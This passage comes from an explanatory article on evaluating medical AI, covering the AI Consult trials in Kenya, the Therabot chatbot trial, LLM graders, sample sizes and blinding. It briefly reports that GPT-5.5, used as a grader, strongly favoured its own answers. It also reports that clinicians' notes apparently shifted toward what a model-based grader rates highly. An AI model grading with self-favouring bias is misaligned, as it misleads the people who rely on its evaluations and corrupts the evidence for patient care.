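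Payers also have a legitimate interest in how long patients stay, because a bed that one patient occupies isn't available to another. But when length of stay makes up 30% of a reward, that interest is hidden inside what looks like a measure of the patient's health. Publishing a separate limit on resources would be more honest. Medicare at least publishes the improvements it pays for under ACCESS.

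Developers may set weights without meaning to. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used 50 dilemmas, each with several medically reasonable options, to infer how much language models and physicians valued the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. Models and physicians both favoured some of these values over others. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) used only two cases to measure how aggressive and risky a model's advice is by default, and how the model responds when a patient states a preference. The default matters because many patients will never state one.

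People are unlikely to agree completely on weights. *Advancing composite outcome measures Insights on weighting components from OMERACT 2023* (2025) reports on a workshop that included patients as partners and found consensus hard to reach. *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* calls such weights "value judgments" and recommends reporting results across a plausible range of them. Reporting a range often narrows the dispute. In the chronic pain example, cautious drug use is the best policy for any k between 200 and 600, so someone who sets k at 250 and someone who sets it at 550 can agree on the policy.

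Clinicians could reasonably set safety limits and let patients choose how much weight each outcome gets within them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests this for cancer, though only as future work. All patients would share the same limits on toxicity, but some would choose longer survival and others a better quality of life. The limits would come from experts' past decisions, so a mistake that most experts share could become a rule.

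### Where clinicians should remain the main judges

Clinicians' judgement should still be the main signal of whether medical advice is correct. A patient usually can't tell that a chatbot has doubled a dose or missed a warning sign, and the error may show in their later health only when it is too late. Nobody should wait for outcomes to find out whether a system handles emergencies correctly, such as by sending people with chest pain to hospital. If a drug combination kills one patient in 10,000, a few thousand questionnaires probably won't reveal it, but a pharmacist may recognise the danger at once. Evaluation also has to rely more on clinicians when patients can't report for themselves, though relatives can often help.

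Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers often use a language model to grade answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI tools' answers to real clinical questions, and three language models then made the same comparisons. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Its average between the specialists and each model was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Newer models may do better, but a model can't replace specialists as a grader if its rankings barely agree with theirs.

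Tan and colleagues' model agreed with clinicians far better, probably because it is easier to tell from a summary whether a patient died or recovered than to judge open-ended medical reasoning. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores on six clinical tasks and found that leading models, given only the published rubrics, matched physicians poorly. Training a small model on 93 scored answers from just two cases improved its grading.

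## Judging medical AI by what happens to patients

Even a grader that always agreed with physicians would measure only their approval of a system's output, so researchers have to follow up with patients to find out whether the system helps them. Researchers have collected both physicians' judgements and patients' outcomes for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Physicians judged that the tool clearly improved care, but nobody has yet shown that patients recover better with it.

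### One tool, several verdicts

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training instead of a full medical degree. AI Consult runs in the background while the officer types. When the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

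*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, when Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and rated them from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda's staff also phoned patients after eight days to ask if they felt better.

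| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, rated by physicians | 29% | 35% | No |
| Treatment errors, rated by physicians | 49% | 57% | No |
| Patient not feeling better after 8 days | 3.8% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Patient went to another clinic or hospital | 3.0% | 2.9% | Yes |

(The error rates follow from the published reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error.)

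The patients' answers are weak evidence, because 61% of patients didn't respond to the call. Going to another clinic is also a poor measure of health. Patients who got inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content if they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. If so, this measure is closer to a satisfaction rating than to a report of health.

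In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a smaller but more reliable test of patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which they established in three steps:

1. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned them on days 3 and 14.
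2. They looked for patients who had returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.
3. Two physicians from a panel of six independently reviewed a summary of each reported event that didn't reveal the group. They decided whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they couldn't agree, a third decided.

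Treatment failure is therefore a clinician label that depends on patients' reports, not a PRO. The physicians' review keeps an unrelated broken arm from counting against the tool, but they could review only what the follow-up found. A patient who was still coughing on day 14 but had stayed at home apparently didn't count as a failure. An officer who correctly refused an antibiotic might also see more patients return, which would make better care look worse.

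Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, so if its patients did worse regardless of the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result is not firm evidence of benefit because its direction depends on the analysis.

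The trial lost touch with only 1% of patients, a far smaller share than the earlier study lost. Of these, 61 were in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That difference of 32 patients is small for a trial of over 9,000, but not compared with 196 failures.

Physicians again rated the AI group's notes more highly, with 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Writers can get a favourable headline by choosing which measure to report. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the results for clinicians before those for patients. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, without mentioning that the raw failure rate was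 slightly higher with the tool.

### Why better ratings might not mean better health

Most of Penda's patients had illnesses that usually go away. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better after eight days. Many of those errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt a week later.

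This limits how much the tool could have achieved. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevents were as dangerous as the rest, preventing 13% of errors would prevent 13% of failures and lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The planners had sized the trial to detect a fall to 1%, so it had little chance of detecting the benefit that the first study implied. They couldn't have planned around that study's results, because the trial began four days after it ended. The tool could do better if it mainly prevents the most dangerous errors.

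Officers also often didn't follow the advice fully. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, the expert panel judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Better adherence might help patients, but low adherence can't explain why physicians saw an improvement and patients didn't, since the same officers' notes got better ratings.

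The ratings may have risen partly because the notes improved more than the care did. The physicians who gave the ratings never saw a patient, and a more complete note makes the same decision look better justified. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. When GPT-4.1 did the grading instead of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. A likely reason is that clinicians using the tool had learned to write the kind of notes that a similar model rates highly.

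The 2026 trial also measured specific decisions, which didn't clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% got the right antibiotic treatment (sometimes none) with the tool and 46% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that care improved as much as the ratings did.

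A two-week trial would also miss some benefits. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and avoiding unnecessary antibiotics slows the spread of resistance in other people. Physicians can already give credit for both, so their ratings still have some value, though they are poor evidence that patients feel better within two weeks.

Some of the control officers had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, which would have made the groups more alike. During that study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. A small benefit that the trial couldn't detect seems more likely than a large benefit or none.

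### How many patients a fair test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a failure rate from p to q, researchers need about

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004², or about 17,300 patients per group. That would be enough if researchers randomised individual patients. AI Consult's trial randomised officers, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The required number grows by the design effect:

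design effect = 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × correlation between one officer's patients

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a correlation of 0.0056 between the outcomes of patients seen by the same officer. The trial would then need about 26,000 patients per group and nearly 600 officers.

Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.75% would take about 69,000 patients per group, or 138,000 in total. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference.

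Penda has 400,000 visits a year but only about 100 clinical officers. If they saw all 138,000 patients, each would see over 1,300, and the design effect would rise to about 8.5. The trial would therefore need many more officers as well as more patients. Switching the tool on and off for each officer would avoid this problem, but when it was off, officers would still remember what they had learned from it.

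A trial that measured symptom scores could detect some benefits with far fewer patients, because every patient's answer would contribute, not just those of the 2% whose treatment fails. With the same patients and design effect, the 2026 trial could have detected a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations in such a score. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 16.2, that is just over one point, which is probably less than patients would notice.

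A score taken on day 3 might show whether patients recover faster, which matters to someone who can't work with a fever. But the average score would barely change if the tool prevented rare disasters. If it saves one patient in 400 from a 50-point drop, the average rises by only about 0.1 points. It would also be hard to find one questionnaire that works for coughs, rashes and stomach pain, and 23% of the patients were under five, so their parents would have to answer. A trial of a general-purpose tool therefore needs both a symptom score and a count of serious events.

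### How often AI trials ask patients

Most trials of medical AI don't use a patient-reported outcome measure (PROM). In *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence*, Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023) examined 627 medical AI trials on the US register ClinicalTrials.gov up to September 2022. They found a patient-reported measure in 152 trials (24%), and only 77 (12%) used one as a main outcome. These figures overstate the use of PROMs because they include ratings of patients' experience and of how easy a device was to use.

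| Type of AI tool | Trials | With a patient-reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| For diagnosis | 217 | 6% |
| For treatment | 183 | 49% |
| For monitoring or supportive care | 64 | 50% |
| Used by clinicians | 395 | 8% |
| Used by patients | 176 | 54% |

(The first three rows sort trials by the tool's purpose and the last two by who uses it, so the same trials appear in both.)

The 6% for diagnostic tools is less bad than it looks. If a system helps a doctor find more polyps during a colonoscopy, patients won't feel different a month later, and the outcome that matters is whether fewer of them get cancer. But a diagnostic tool can cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures, which patients can report. The 8% for tools that clinicians use is harder to defend, since many of those tools are supposed to improve treatment.

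In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found 73 randomised trials of generative AI published by April 2026, up from the five that an earlier review had found in late 2024. But the median trial had only 100 participants. With 50 people per group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. In a trial of depression like StayWell, that would be 2.7 points on the PHQ-8, four times the difference StayWell found between adaptive and random tips.

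### Therabot and the choice of control group

The Therabot trial is the best-known trial of a generative chatbot with PROMs as its main outcomes. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) randomised 210 US adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. One group could use Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-written therapy conversations, for four weeks, and the other went on a waiting list.

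After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 6.1 points among people using Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is large for software, and it persisted four weeks later. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, regression to the mean can't explain the difference between them. The waiting-list group's scores fell by about as much as those of StayWell's control group. But comparing the chatbot with a waiting list can show only that it is better than waiting, not whether the therapy in its replies matters or whether any friendly chatbot would work as well.

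Waiting may even be worse than having no treatment. In *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014), Furukawa, Noma and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment and weren't promised any. Someone who expects help in eight weeks may put off looking for it elsewhere. The two groups were mostly in different trials, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap, but the finding is a good reason to treat the 3.5 points with caution.

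The right control group depends on the decision that someone has to make:

- A health service with a long waiting list needs to know whether the chatbot beats waiting, so a waiting list is a fair comparison.
- A patient choosing between a chatbot and a therapist needs a trial that compares the two.
- A developer who says the therapeutic content works needs a control chatbot that is equally pleasant and available but gives no therapy.
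- A developer who says the system learns needs a control group that gets the same options at random, as in StayWell.

The last two comparisons usually give smaller differences, because the control group gets some of the benefit too. Developers therefore have an incentive to compare their chatbot with a waiting list, and a large effect in that comparison shouldn't count as evidence that the chatbot is better than a product tested against a stronger control.

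### Does knowing the treatment inflate the benefit?

Therabot's users knew they were getting the treatment and rated their own outcomes, so raised expectations could have improved their scores. Blinding, or keeping people from knowing which treatment they got, would prevent this. Blinding was easy in the AI Consult trial because patients never saw the officer's screen, but it is hard when the treatment is a conversation.

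Researchers disagree about how much blinding matters. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) examined 12 trials that had randomised some patients to a blinded comparison and others to an unblinded one. The reported benefit was 0.56 standard deviations larger without blinding. PHQ-9 changes in the Therabot trial had a standard deviation of about 6, so a bias that large would be about 3.4 points, almost the whole effect the trial reported.

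However, ten of the 12 trials tested acupuncture, where expectations may matter more than usual. In the other two, the gap was 0.17 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. A gap that size would be about one point on the PHQ-9, leaving most of Therabot's benefit intact.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments. For patient-reported outcomes, the odds ratios in trials that hadn't blinded patients were 0.91 times those in blinded trials. A figure below 1 means the unblinded trials showed a larger apparent benefit. But the 95% interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with serious exaggeration or with none. Unblinded trials can also differ from blinded ones in ways such as size and quality, which could hide a real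 effect of blinding.

Hróbjartsson's comparison better isolates the effect of blinding, while Moustgaard's covers a wider range of treatments. Neither covers chatbots. The larger analysis found no clear effect, but that doesn't show that lack of blinding is harmless. Subtracting 0.56 standard deviations from the estimated benefit in every unblinded trial would be a mistake, partly because some of that difference may be real relief that came from hope.

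Trials of chatbots can reduce bias from participants' expectations more easily than trials of surgery. Researchers can give everyone a chatbot and hide which version they have, at little extra cost. They can also ask participants beforehand how much they expect to improve, and afterwards which version they think they had. If most guess correctly, the blinding may have failed, or people who improved may have assumed they had the better version.

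### From old records to everyday use

Running a randomised trial of every idea would be wasteful, but giving patients an untested system would be dangerous. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, divides the evidence for a treatment policy into six stages. Zhao doesn't say where PROMs belong, but the earlier stages need different measures from the later ones. The table pairs the stages with the measures that suit them best.

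| Stage | Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is this the right decision and the right goal? | Patients' and clinicians' views on which outcomes matter |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | PROMs from before treatment, reasons for treatment, response rates |
| Estimation | Does the policy look better than current care? | Later PROMs and survival |
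| Stress testing | Does the result hold up under plausible changes? | The same outcomes by patient group, plus clinicians' checks for dangerous advice |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Clinicians' ratings in a silent test, then PROMs and serious events in a randomised trial |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | PROMs from a random sample, safety reports and deaths |

In a silent test, the system runs on real cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its advice. Because the advice can't affect patients' outcomes, clinicians have to judge whether it is good. Penda did something similar in the 2025 study, running AI Consult for the control group without showing clinicians its output. Before the study, Penda's staff had checked 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice, but with so few cases, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have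 been as high as about 3%.

Zhao's main complaint is that researchers often treat a good score on old records as if it showed better care. He recommends that every study state the highest stage it has reached. The vasopressin rule from the OVISS study reached only external validation on old records. AI Consult and Therabot have both reached randomised trials, but Therabot's trial had a weaker control group, so the stage alone doesn't show how good the evidence is.

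Zhao also warns that studies of health apps often measure an immediate change in behaviour rather than lasting health. PEARL's step counts are an example. A quick measure is fine for deciding which version to test next, as long as the final trial uses an outcome that patients care about.

Monitoring is especially important for AI because AI products keep changing. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A newer model might give better advice, or clinicians might accept more of it. Developers can't run a trial with 138,000 patients for every update. They could repeat the clinicians' checks each time, then randomly assign the old or new version to each patient's clinician and collect symptom scores and reports of serious events. They would also have to record which version each patient's clinician used. Ko and colleagues found that only 17 of 74 reports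 fully described the version.

Symptom scores can't replace safety reports at this stage. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, two of them about patients who died. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult had raised several red alerts, but the clinician was in the control group and couldn't see them. The other was a baby with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool at a time when its alerts didn't always appear. Reviewers thought AI Consult's advice might have prevented both deaths, and no follow-up questionnaire could have recorded either patient's outcome.
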